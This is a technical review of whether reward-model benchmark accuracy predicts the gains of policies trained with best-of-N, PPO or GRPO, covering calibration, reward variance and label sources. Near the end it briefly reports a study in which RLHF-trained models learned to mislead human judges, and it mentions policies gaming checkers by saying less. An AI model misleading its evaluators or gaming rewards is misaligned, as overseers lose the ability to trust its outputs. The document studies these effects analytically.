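Ivison and colleagues trained four reward models on different preference datasets, 60,000 pairs each, and used them to train policies with PPO. The RM-Bench paper compared these reward models' accuracy with the policies' results across math, code and safety tests. The correlation was 0.55 for accuracy on RM-Bench (p = 0.07) and 0.21 for accuracy on RewardBench (p = 0.51).

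These p-values match a calculation with 12 data points, one for each of the four reward models on each of the three kinds of task. The points are not independent because several come from the same reward model, so the p-values understate the real uncertainty. Liu and colleagues also chose Hard accuracy for math and safety but Normal accuracy for code, arguing that code usually comes in one consistent style. That may be true, but choosing the measure separately for each task can easily raise a correlation when there are so few reward models.

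The four reward models' own scores raise a more basic problem.

| Training data | Math, Hard (%) | Math, Normal (%) | Math, Easy (%) | Code, Normal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 36.0 | 56.3 | 70.6 | 50.7 |
| StackExchange | 15.9 | 51.2 | 85.8 | 53.7 |
| Chatbot Arena | 13.9 | 50.9 | 88.1 | 50.6 |
| Nectar | 63.6 | 47.8 | 32.1 | 49.1 |

When both responses have the same style, only the Anthropic-HH reward model does clearly better than chance on math. None of the four reward models does so on code, where there are 228 prompts and the standard error is up to three points. The Nectar reward model has by far the highest Hard accuracy on math, but this is because it prefers short, plain responses, as its Easy accuracy of 32% shows. For these four models, Hard accuracy on math mostly measures style preference, so any relationship between it and the policies' math results does not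 reflect the value of recognizing a correct solution.

On safety, however, the four reward models averaged between 56.5% and 77.3%, and the Chatbot Arena reward model scored lowest. Ivison and colleagues had found that training with Arena votes made a policy much less safe. Safety may well account for much of the 0.55.

RM-Bench also reports a result on open-ended chat. One response in each of its chat pairs contains a factual error, so the pairs are closer to correctness items than to preference votes. Liu and colleagues compared reward models' Hard accuracy on these pairs with how much of its Arena-Hard score each policy kept after adjusting for length and formatting. Policies trained with reward models that had higher Hard accuracy depended less on style. Items with factual labels therefore predicted a policy's reliance on style in chat, but this comparison did not cover the overall quality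 of its responses.

### Equal at choosing code, unequal at training

*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) studies coding agents, which fix reported problems in real software by reading files, editing them and running commands over many steps. Its reward models take the full record of an attempt and estimate the probability that it solved the problem. Unit tests supply the labels. The main test set contains 32 attempts at each of the 500 human-checked problems in SWE-bench Verified.

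Two of these reward models, A and B, were almost equally good at best-of-32. Choosing with A raised the share of solved problems by 4.7 points and choosing with B by 4.5, a difference of one problem in 500. But in reinforcement learning, the policy trained with A improved smoothly, while training with B became unstable and collapsed.

Other measurements on the same kind of data did separate the two. A's AUC was 0.095 higher, so it separated successes from failures better overall, and it was about three times better calibrated. A reward model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the attempts that it scores at 0.7 are successful. To measure this, the team sorted the attempts into ten bins by score and calculated the expected calibration error:

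$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\,\text{share successful in bin } m - \text{average score in bin } m\,\big|,$$

where $n_m$ is the number of attempts in bin $m$ and $n$ is the total. Zero is perfect.

Best-of-32 depends only on which attempt the reward model scores highest. In reinforcement learning, every attempt's score affects the policy, so a reward model that often scores failures above successes will often push the policy in the wrong direction, even if its top choice is usually good.

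A and B had 20,000 training examples each but differed in several other ways. A learned from attempts by several models on several collections of problems, with two successful attempts for every failed one. B learned from one outside model's attempts on a single collection, with four failures for every success. A more controlled comparison in the same paper shows that the ratio of successes to failures alone can change calibration with little effect on selection. For attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max, moving from two successes per failure to four failures per success raised the calibration error from 0.12 to 0.30 and the best-of-32 result from 71.0% to 71.8%.

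It is less clear that calibration caused the collapse. A reward model that scores every attempt at the average success rate is perfectly calibrated but gives the policy nothing to learn from. So Shum and colleagues can't be right in general that training with perfectly calibrated scores would, on average, change the policy in the same way as training with the true labels. Their training method also compares each attempt with others on the same problem, so adding a constant to every score would make calibration worse without affecting training. That wouldn't change AUC, but with only A and B to compare, the experiment can't show whether calibration or AUC matters more.

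The team later trained SWE-RM, a reward model that does well on all three measures, and compared it with a poorly calibrated one that was about as good at selection. The table shows the percentage of problems the resulting policies solved on four other tests.

| Reward used in training | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
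| Unit tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Unit tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated reward model | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

SWE-RM alone did about as well as the unit tests, and combining the two did slightly better. On SWE-bench Verified, the combination reached 54.8%, against 51.8% for unit tests alone, a difference of 15 problems. The losses from the poorly calibrated reward model are much larger and appear on all four tests, so they are unlikely to be noise.

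A correctness set was the right kind of test for a developer who trains coding agents, but the usual best-of-N score did not show the difference that mattered. Shum and colleagues evaluated the reward models and the main policies on the same 500 problems, so the test matched the task about as closely as possible.

### Chat: the same accuracy and opposite results

*R-Align* covers a similar case for open-ended requests. Its reward models are generative: they write an explanation before naming the better of two responses. RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B scored within 0.6 points of each other on each of HelpSteer3, RewardBench 2 and the human part of PPE. Each then supplied the reward for training a Qwen3-8B policy with PPO on Chatbot Arena prompts. The policy earned +1 if the reward model preferred its response to a stored one from another model, and −1 if not. Reward rose in both runs, but only the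 policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, while the average score of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

The paper attributes the difference to correct choices made for bad reasons. In one example, a user says that a presentation went terribly, and a reward model correctly picks a sympathetic response over a clinical one but gives the bulleted list as its reason. A policy trained with this reward model could learn to write more lists without becoming more sympathetic. On the human-preference part of PPE, the explanation missed the deciding reason for 62% of RRM-32B's correct choices, compared with 37% of Qwen3-14B's.

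The paper's alternative to accuracy, called the F-Score, counts a choice only if the explanation also agrees with a reference explanation:

$$\text{F-Score} = \text{accuracy} \times (1 - \text{share of correct choices with a bad explanation}).$$

For RRM-32B on HelpSteer3, this is 0.747 × 0.41, or about 31%. Gemini-3-Pro wrote the reference explanations and judged the agreement. In a check on 53 cases, its judgments largely matched those of human annotators (F1 score of 0.90).

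The F-Score correlates more strongly than ordinary accuracy with the policies' average results on HelpSteer3 (0.95 against 0.37), RewardBench 2 (0.92 against 0.38) and PPE's human part (0.96 against 0.22). Much of this gap comes from RRM-32B, one of what appear to be seven reward models. Without it, the recomputed correlations are 0.90 against 0.81 on HelpSteer3, 0.81 against 0.66 on RewardBench 2 and 0.92 against 0.65 on PPE's human part. RRM-32B is a fair test because predicting a collapse is valuable, but it is only one case. The comparison also favors the F-Score because the team had trained two of the reward models to give explanations that agree with references from Gemini-3-Pro.

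The average combines three chat tests (WildBench, Arena-Hard v2 and MultiChallenge) with five tests that have checkable answers (two years of the AIME mathematics competition, GPQA, LiveCodeBench and IFBench). The six policies with published results all gained 12 to 22 points on the chat tests but lost 0.6 to 4.1 points on the checkable tests. The table shows recomputed correlations between ordinary accuracy and each group of results.

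| Benchmark | Source of the label | Chat tests | Checkable tests | Chat, without Qwen3-8B | Checkable, without Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, human part | Users' votes | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.78 |
| HelpSteer3 | Human ratings | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| RewardBench 2 | Mostly correctness | 0.96 | −0.30 | 0.90 | 0.39 |

With all six reward models included, PPE's human-preference part seems to show the expected pattern, with a high correlation for chat and almost none for checkable tasks. But RewardBench 2, which contains no human votes, predicted the chat results even better and did worst on the checkable ones.

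The last two columns show that leaving out one reward model, Qwen3-8B, changes the results substantially. Used as a reward model for a copy of itself, Qwen3-8B produced the smallest gain in chat and the smallest loss on checkable tests. Without it, PPE's human part predicts checkable results well and chat results poorly, the reverse of what one would expect. Only the high correlation between RewardBench 2 and chat results remains. But with all six reward models included, that correlation is not significantly higher than the one between PPE's human part and chat results (Williams's test gives t = 1.8, and significance would need 3.2).

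### Preferences of individual users

*Personalized RewardBench* tests whether reward models can pick the response that suits a particular person. Each question comes with a list of points the user wanted covered. Gemini-3-Flash wrote one response to cover them and another to avoid them, and the first counts as better. Human annotators rated both types of response highly for factuality, relevance and helpfulness, but for coverage of the user's points, the better responses averaged about 4.9 out of 5 and the worse ones about 1.5. The task is open-ended, but the label is based on a written list, so it resembles a correctness label more than a human preference vote.

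The paper compares this benchmark with two sets of human preferences. One comes from Chatbot Arena and the other from PRISM, a collection of feedback from individual users in many cultures. Six reward models each chose the best of 16 responses from a small policy with half a billion parameters, and each also trained that policy with PPO. The Spearman correlations between benchmark ranking and outcome were:

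| Benchmark | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, personalized | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| PRISM, personalized | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Personalized RewardBench | 0.26 | 0.37 |

With only six reward models, these figures are weak evidence that votes fail to predict gains even on open-ended tasks. About a quarter of all random orderings of six models would have a correlation of 0.37 or more. The paper argues that the rankings are robust because each accuracy comes from roughly a thousand pairs in each subject area. That many pairs makes each reward model's accuracy precise, but the correlation is still based on only six reward models.

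The underlying results show where the low correlations come from. Accuracy is the average over three subject areas, and policy scores run from 0 to 1. The starting policy scored 0.136.

| Reward model | Accuracy (%) | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9 | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 68.5 | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork-V2-1B | 66.9 | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork-V2-3B | 66.8 | 0.190 | 0.093 |
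| InternLM2-20B | 65.9 | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4 | 0.219 | 0.329 |

InternLM2-1.8B scored barely above chance on the benchmark but produced the second-best policy, almost level with the best. Without this model, the benchmark's correlations would rise to 0.70 for best-of-16 and 0.90 for PPO. The best reward model ranked first on the benchmark, but a developer who used the benchmark to eliminate the worst models would have discarded the second-best.

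The benchmark also had a considerable advantage over the other two, so its correlation of 0.37 is modest. A language model scored the policies by checking their responses to the benchmark's own questions against the same lists of points that had defined the better response. The human-preference sets had different questions and standards.

Best-of-16 and PPO ranked the six reward models almost identically, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94, whereas in the experiment by Malik and colleagues a good best-of-16 result did little to predict a good PPO result. PPO training with these six models included no penalty for drifting from the starting policy, and seven of the 18 PPO scores for individual subject areas ended up below the starting policy's. The PPO results may therefore mostly reflect which reward models could withstand training without that penalty.

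The InternLM2 models also provide rough evidence that high accuracy on math does not guarantee a good chat policy. Of the nearly 40 reward models that Liu and colleagues tested, the 7-billion-parameter version had the highest average accuracy on math (71%) and the 20-billion-parameter version the second highest (67%). Of the policies compared here, the smaller model produced the best and the larger model the worst. The smaller model had also produced the better policy of the two in the Chatbot Arena experiment.

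### Votes and correctness labels on the same reward models

None of the three studies of math and code scored its reward models on human votes, so they can't show whether votes would have predicted worse. In all five studies, including the two of open-ended tasks, the researchers who proposed the benchmark or metric also chose the outcome it was tested against, and their proposal came out ahead. A fairer test needs both kinds of label on the same reward models, and the table collects the results that allow this. All correlations are recomputed Pearson correlations with pairwise accuracy, except that the last two columns for *R-Align* use its versions of PPE's human part and RewardBench 2.

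| Experiment | Outcome | Reward models | Human votes | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frick and colleagues, DPO | Arena votes | 9 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| *R-Align*, PPO | Chat tests | 6 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Malik and colleagues, best-of-16 | Mostly checkable tests | 14 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Malik and colleagues, PPO, same lineage | Mostly checkable tests | 9 | 0.12 | −0.44 |
| *R-Align*, PPO | Checkable tests | 6 | 0.05 | −0.30 |

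The matching kind of label predicted better for only one of the five outcomes. Votes had the higher correlation with Arena votes, but Chatbot Arena supplied both sets of votes. Correctness had the higher correlation with chat tests, and votes had the higher correlation with the three checkable outcomes. None of these differences is large enough to establish the opposite rule, particularly since RewardBench 2 is only an approximate correctness set and two of the rows share the same six reward models. But a developer has no good reason to expect votes to predict chat gains better, or checkable labels to predict math and code gains better, just because the label suits the task.

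Matching the subject has somewhat more support, at least for best-of-N. RewardBench 2's Math domain predicted best-of-16 results on math tests especially well, and RewardMATH did the same in its own validation. But matching the subject isn't enough either, since RewardBench's older math items failed even though they had the same subject and kind of label as RewardMATH. The two sets differed in who wrote the solutions and in how many wrong ones the reward model had to reject.

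## Is it the label or the responses that make a test set predictive?

RewardMATH is a better predictor than RewardBench's older math items because of its solutions, not its kind of label. In experiments that keep the kind of label fixed, changing the responses can turn a nearly useless test set into a very good predictor. Nobody appears to have changed the kind of label while keeping the responses fixed in an experiment with trained policies.

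### The two parts of PPE differ in more than their labels

| | Human-preference part | Correctness part |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the label | One user's vote | Answer key, unit tests or another program |
| Prompts | Users' own requests to a chatbot | Questions from five public benchmarks |
| Source of the responses | Two different models out of 20 | One model, sampled repeatedly |
| Responses per prompt | 2 | 32 |
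| Noise in the label | Differences in taste, missed errors | Lucky guesses, wrong answer keys |

Any of these differences could explain why one part predicts better than the other. For example, a reward model might do well on the human part by recognizing the stronger chatbot's style, but then train a poor policy. The human part would have predicted badly because of where its responses came from, and checking those responses with a program instead of a vote might not have helped.

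The amount of noise also varies between sets of votes. *BigCodeArena* (2025) collects votes on code that people can run before choosing. Two experienced programmers voted again on 470 of its conversations. They agreed with the original votes 80.4% and 86.0% of the time, and with each other 83.2% of the time. If everyone's errors are independent, two voters with error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$ satisfy

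$$(1-2e_1)(1-2e_2) = 2 \times \text{agreement} - 1.$$

Solving this for the three pairs of voters gives an error rate of about 9% for the original votes. Noise at that rate shrinks the differences between reward models by about a fifth. An error rate of 25%, which is plausible for Anthropic-HH, would halve them.

### Ten reward models and a known true reward

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) removed label noise from the comparison by treating a reward model as the true reward. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct into ten reward models on the same set of about 105,000 preference pairs, flipping a different share of the labels for each model. They then used each model in turn as the true reward and treated the other nine as flawed copies, which gave 90 combinations.

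Every combination used the true reward both to label which test response was better and to measure how good the policy became. The labels therefore had no errors and matched the outcome measure exactly, which is impossible with a real test set.

The policy also started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The team optimized it with best-of-N ($N$ = 1,280) or with PPO, without a penalty for drifting from the starting policy. They measured what share of the possible gain each flawed reward model delivered:

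$$\text{share of gain} = \frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}.$$

Here $J$ is the average true reward, $\pi_0$ the starting policy, $\pi$ the policy optimized with the flawed reward model, and $\pi^*$ the policy optimized the same way with the true reward. A share of 1 means the flaws did not reduce the gain, and a negative share means the policy got worse.

On 2,733 prompts from RewardBench, the Spearman correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. The team call the relationship weak, and reward models with similar accuracy often led to quite different policies. Under PPO, the most accurate reward model had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.52, close to the 0.5 it would get if its policy always ranked second.

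The experiment had no biased voters or faulty answer keys, so these imperfect correlations must come from the prompts, the responses, the accuracy measure or the optimization.

### Changing the responses and the prompts

The team next built test sets from one model's responses at a time. The table gives the Spearman correlations with the policy results.

| Source of the test responses | Best-of-N | PPO |
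|---|---|---|
| Several models (original RewardBench) | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3-8B, the policy's own model | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.70 | 0.53 |

Responses from the policy's own model gave the lowest correlation for best-of-N and the highest for PPO. The lead under PPO is small, given that drawing new responses from the same model typically shifted the correlation by about 0.05. An appendix also gives 0.48 for the same reward models under PPO without a penalty, where the main result is 0.61. The experiment therefore gives little reason to require responses from the policy's own model.

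The quality of the responses mattered more than their source. The team ranked the responses to each prompt by true reward, then drew the better and worse response in each pair from different parts of the ranking. Pairs of a middling and a poor response best predicted results for best-of-N, while pairs of a very good and a middling response best predicted results for PPO. The team attributes this difference to PPO pushing the policy further toward high-scoring responses, which the reward model then has to judge correctly.

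Here the kind of label restricts the choice of responses. A program that marks answers right or wrong can't label the pairs that best predicted PPO results, because it can't separate an excellent correct answer from an adequate one. Human voters can at least try to make that distinction.

The prompts mattered too. The next table shows how well accuracy on each RewardBench category predicted results in the same category, alongside the best predictor from any other category.

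| Outcome category | Best-of-N, same category | Best-of-N, best other | PPO, same category | PPO, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.53 | 0.68 (hard chat) | 0.35 | 0.61 (safety) |
| Hard chat | 0.68 | 0.66 (safety) | 0.48 | 0.58 (safety) |
| Code | 0.72 | 0.65 (safety) | 0.53 | 0.46 (safety) |
| Math | 0.61 | 0.34 (hard chat) | 0.15 | 0.31 (safety) |
| Safety | 0.69 | 0.71 (hard chat) | 0.53 | 0.52 (hard chat) |

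Accuracy on math was by far the best predictor of math results for best-of-N, but the worst of the five under PPO. The team suggests that different types of prompts influence one another during PPO because every update changes the whole policy, whereas best-of-N treats each prompt separately. All these figures use the same kind of label, so a test set can lose its advantage on its own subject even when the kind of label stays the same.

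The team also had GPT-4o reword a growing share of the test prompts without changing their meaning. This had little effect on the correlation for best-of-N but steadily lowered it for PPO.

Increasing the number of responses to five per prompt and using all ten possible pairs raised the correlation slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. For a fixed total number of responses, more responses per prompt generally worked better than more prompts, but the advantage shrank as the test set grew. For a fixed number of noisy human comparisons, extra responses helped up to a point for best-of-N but had no significant benefit for PPO.

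Calibration error, which Shum and colleagues consider important for coding agents, had almost no correlation with best-of-N results (0.17) or PPO results (0.06).

Random label flips are an artificial way to make reward models worse. The team tried two other ways with best-of-N, varying the size of the base model and varying the amount of training data. Accuracy predicted the results much less well when the reward models differed in the amount of training data, possibly because those models were very similar to one another. The experiments show how much prompts and responses can matter when the label is perfect. They never varied the kind of label, so they don't show how much is lost by replacing a checker with voters.

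### What later work confirmed

Several of these findings have held up. Shum and colleagues and *R-Align* both found reward models with nearly equal scores that trained very different policies. Malik and colleagues tested far more reward models and found that accuracy predicts best-of-N results better than PPO results. Shang and colleagues gave more weight to test pairs whose responses the policy was likely to generate, but this did not consistently make accuracy more predictive. Their result fits the earlier finding that test responses need not come from the policy.

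The strongest evidence that responses matter comes from the follow-up to RewardMATH. Kim kept the same 500 math problems and kind of label, and changed only which correct and wrong solutions the reward models compared. The outcome was overoptimization in best-of-N, meaning how far a reward model's scores for its chosen solutions departed from their actual correctness. The table shows seven of the 16 designs, with the squared correlation across 14 reward models for one of the two policies.

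| Correct solution | Wrong solution | Squared correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | One from an unaligned GPT-4 | 0.03 |
| Written by a person | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.25 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | One from an unaligned GPT-4 | 0.18 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | One from GPT-4o, in three styles | 0.21 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.92 |
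| Three from randomly chosen models | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |

Replacing only the correct solutions or only the wrong ones helped a little, while replacing both raised the squared correlation from 0.03 to 0.82. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the rewritten ones 407, and the unaligned GPT-4 tended to be wordy, so replacing only one kind still let a reward model tell them apart partly by length. Using three solutions from different models also helped a lot, whereas using three restyled copies of one wrong solution made little difference.

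These results concern selection on the same problems used in the test. The test also agreed well with PPO results, though less closely. Scoring the test by giving credit only when every correct solution outscored every wrong one worked well for best-of-N, but averaging over all the pairs worked better for PPO.

### Better captions and lower benchmark scores

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, October 2026) reported a case where a reward model improved at its job while its benchmark score fell. The team's reward models judge responses about images. Each is a small scoring layer on top of a vision-language model whose weights stay fixed, and the smallest has 2,048 trainable parameters. The team first trained it to prefer a caption from the web over an edited copy, such as one that changed a red fence to blue.

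They then retrained it on the policy's own outputs. The policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt. Simple programs compared answers to questions with an answer key and checked captions for objects that were not in the picture. This produced 3,462 pairs of one verified and one failed answer, 70% of them from questions.

The team used the retrained reward model to choose the best of 16 captions on four combinations of policy and prompt set. On average, 32% of the chosen captions mentioned an absent object, compared with 37% when the policy wrote its most likely caption, a drop of 5.1 points (95% interval 3.1 to 7.1). When a larger reward model trained only on edited captions made the choice, the share was about 40%, worse than with no selection. On a prompt set that the team had left out of the retraining, the retrained model still lowered the share by 4.1 points.

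Meanwhile, accuracy on VL-RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs about images, fell from 67.9% to 61.5%. The abstract slightly overstates the result when it says that scores fell on every reward benchmark. Accuracy on the reasoning part of another benchmark, MMRB2, rose from 53.3% to 53.9%, and a version with a 4-billion-parameter base that continued from the earlier training gained a point on VL-RewardBench.

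Li and colleagues attribute the split to which responses are compared. The benchmark compares responses from other models, while the retraining pairs compare this policy's successes with its own failures. But retraining changed the source of the labels as well as the responses, so this experiment can't separate their effects either. The same program also checked the captions for training and measured the final result. The gain is therefore narrower than an overall improvement in captions, since a caption can avoid mentioning absent objects by saying less.

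Another experiment in the same paper better isolates the effect of the responses. The team trained one reward model on caption edits that the image-matching model CLIP could detect and another on edits that it couldn't. Both used the same labeling rule, that the original caption beats the edited copy. The models scored 60.3% and 59.7% on the development benchmark, but on VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs the first scored 78.4% and the second 72.0%.

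The gain in selection did not carry over to training. Before DPO, 44.6% of the policy's captions mentioned an object that was not in the image. DPO reduced this to 41.4% with verified pairs, 41.2% with randomly chosen pairs, and 39.0% with pairs chosen by the older, larger reward model. If the only goal had been a better DPO policy, the lower benchmark score would not have been misleading.

### Labeling the same pairs twice

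To isolate the effect of the label, a team would have to label the same response pairs in two ways. They would collect one correct and one incorrect response to each of a set of prompts with checkable answers, and a program would label which was correct. Voters would then choose between the same two responses without seeing the answer key. The team would measure each reward model's accuracy against both sets of labels, then train a policy with each model to see which accuracy better predicted the policy's gains. They should measure those gains with both human votes and checkable tests, so that the choice of outcome doesn't favor either label.

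Let $d$ be the share of pairs on which the program and the voters disagree, $a$ the reward model's accuracy where they agree, and $b$ the share of disputed pairs on which it sides with the program. Its two accuracies are

$$A_{\text{checker}} = (1-d)a + db, \qquad A_{\text{votes}} = (1-d)a + d(1-b),$$

and they differ by $d(2b-1)$. Suppose the labels disagree on 20% of pairs. A reward model with $a$ = 0.80 and $b$ = 0.70 scores 78% against the program and 70% against the votes. One with $a$ = 0.82 and $b$ = 0.40 scores 74% and 78%. The two labels put these reward models in opposite orders, entirely because of the disputed fifth of the pairs.

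Collecting several votes per pair would help separate noise from bias. If each vote is wrong 25% of the time at random, a majority of five is wrong about 10% of the time. Errors that voters share, such as preferring wrong answers that are stated confidently, would remain. The effect of the response source could also be measured by drawing both responses from the same model in half of the pairs and from two different models in the other half.

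Some existing studies contain parts of this design:

- Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people judge answers and programs with known correctness before and after PPO. People made more errors after training, so $d$ depends on which policy wrote the responses. The study did not compare test sets for reward models.
- *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2025) used DPO to train a policy on pairs chosen by a preference reward model, with and without added correctness checks. The checks led to better results on several standard tests. This varies the signal used for training, not the label used for testing.
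- *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (2024) offers both kinds of label for code in one benchmark, but as separate sets: 660 pairs of correct and wrong programs, and 145 pairs on which three developers did not conflict.

*SWE-IF* (2025) gives a reason to expect that disputed pairs would contain more than noise. Across 31 language models, working code and adherence to other instructions together predicted human preference much better than either did alone. Voters on code therefore seem to reward responses that follow those other instructions, which unit tests don't check.

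Different labels can still produce the same ranking. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares crowdworker and expert labels on the same MultiPref pairs. The two groups disagreed on many pairs but ranked the six chatbots identically. With ten chatbots, the same amount of disagreement would change the ranking with probability 0.86. Comparing labels therefore requires many reward models, including some of similar quality.

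PPE would make a first test easier, because Frick and colleagues have already trained and rated nine policies. Collecting five votes on each of 2,000 correctness pairs would mean 10,000 votes, somewhat fewer than they collected for the policies. Rescoring the nine reward models on these votes would show whether the label changes their ranking. Settling which label predicts better would require training many more policies.

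## Why can a reward model score better and train a worse policy?

Accuracy on a test set depends only on how a reward model orders the responses. Training also depends on how far apart it scores them, which responses it misjudges, and how it scores responses that the policy only learns to write during training. Neither checkable-answer accuracy nor human-preference accuracy measures these things, so a reward model can score better on either and still train a worse policy.

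### Order is enough for best-of-N but not for training

PPO, RLOO and GRPO are policy-gradient methods. They estimate how small changes to the policy's weights would affect its average reward, then change the weights in the direction that raises it. In the simplest case there is one prompt, and the policy gives each possible response $i$ a number $\theta_i$, called a logit. The probability of the response is $\pi_i = e^{\theta_i}/\sum_j e^{\theta_j}$, the average reward is $V = \sum_i \pi_i r_i$, and the gradient for each logit is

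$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta_i} = \pi_i\,(r_i - V).$$

An update raises the logit of a response whose reward is above average, and raises it more if the reward is further above average or the policy already produces the response often.

Suppose the policy answers correctly with probability 0.2. Two reward models both score the right answer above the wrong one, but by different amounts.

| | Rewards 1 and 0 | Rewards 0.55 and 0.45 |
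|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Best-of-4 returns a right answer | 59% | 59% |
| Average reward $V$ | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| Push on the right answer's logit | 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.16 | 0.2 × 0.08 = 0.016 |
| Right answers after unlimited training with a penalty | 99.98% | 40% |

Best-of-N makes the same choices with either reward model. In training without a penalty, the second model needs ten times as many small updates for the same improvement. The last row adds a penalty of strength $\beta = 0.1$ for drifting from the starting policy. The best policy is then proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, and a reward difference of 0.1 is too small to overcome the penalty, however long training lasts.

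Multiplying all the rewards by ten would fix this example, but it would not help a reward model that separates responses clearly on some prompts and barely at all on others.

### Reward variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this separation by the reward variance, which is the variance of the reward model's scores over the responses that the policy itself writes to a prompt. In the example it is 0.16 for the first reward model and 0.0016 for the second. They prove that the time needed to raise the average true reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

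$$(\text{average reward variance})^{-1/3}.$$

A hundredfold drop in variance therefore makes training at least 4.6 times slower, and in the example training is ten times slower.

Training a policy with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, because the reward model can rank all the likely responses correctly while giving them nearly equal scores. Training can be fast even with a reward model that gets almost every pair wrong, if it gives one good response a much higher score than everything else. Reward variance also depends on the policy, so which of two reward models works better can depend on the starting policy. For best-of-N, however, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

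To test this, the team trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters using RLOO, and treated the scores of an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and other models' responses from the UltraFeedback dataset. For a sixth, they divided the true reward by 1,000 on half of the prompts, which keeps every ranking correct. The order in the last column follows from the paper's rank correlations after one epoch of training.

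| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses (%) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses (%) | Rank by true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% the policy's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 | 3 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6 | 73.2 | 2 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 | 1 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6 | 75.4 | 4 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 | 6 |
| Perfect order, shrunken rewards | 0.111 | 100 | 100 | 5 |

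Reward variance had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with the true gain, while both kinds of accuracy had negative correlations. The artificial sixth model caused the negative correlation for accuracy on the policy's own responses. Ranking the other five models by this accuracy gives the same order as ranking them by reward variance, so both measures have a rank correlation of 0.60 with the true gain. Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses has a rank correlation of −0.30 even without the sixth model. The experiment therefore shows that accuracy can fail in principle, but for ordinary reward models it gives stronger evidence about where the test responses should come from.

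The link was also weaker in four variations with a smaller Pythia policy, where reward variance correlated with the true gain at 0.26 to 0.41. Reward variance correlated much more strongly with the rise in the reward model's own score (0.66 to 0.94).

High reward variance doesn't help if the reward model is often wrong. In another experiment, the team trained six policies with each of four public reward models. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for all six policies and the lowest accuracy on their responses. It always produced the largest rise in its own score, but for four policies it produced the smallest true gain. Choosing a reward model by benchmark accuracy would have worked fairly well here. The model with the best RewardBench score produced the largest true gain for four of the six policies, though once by a margin within the noise, and came within 16% of the best gain for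 the other two.

### Does normalizing the rewards solve the problem?

GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. In the worked example, the standard deviations are 0.4 and 0.04, so after this division the push on the right answer's logit is 0.4 with either reward model. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes the same cancellation for right-or-wrong rewards, where a factor shared by all responses to a prompt drops out.

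Razin and colleagues normalized their rewards, but they used a single mean and standard deviation for each reward model across all prompts. This does not remove the thousandfold shrinkage on half of the prompts. Normalizing within each prompt would, so their perfectly accurate reward model should then train about as well as the true reward. They ran GRPO, which normalizes within each prompt, only with the four public reward models, and benchmark scores still did not reliably predict gains. For the smallest Pythia policy, the reward model with the best RewardBench score produced a true gain of 0.067, about half of the best result (0.131).

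Normalization can't help when all the responses in a group receive the same reward. Standard implementations then set the update for that prompt to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains. If the differences are small, normalization enlarges the reward model's random errors along with them. Suppose both reward models in the example add random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. Real differences then account for 94% of the variance in the first model's scores but only 14% in the second's. After normalization, both sets of scores have the same total variance, so the policy trained with the second model learns mostly from random errors.

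*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports results that fit this calculation. Not dividing by the standard deviation improved training when rewards were noisy and close together, but made little difference on math problems with right-or-wrong rewards. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum error of the normalized gradient estimate is inversely proportional to the reward variance, other things being equal.

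*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), which trains models to recommend items that people have named, provides an extreme case. Normalization can give a recommendation named by one of 40 people the same weight as one named by all 40. One training run with such rewards diverged, but another that also controlled for length went well.

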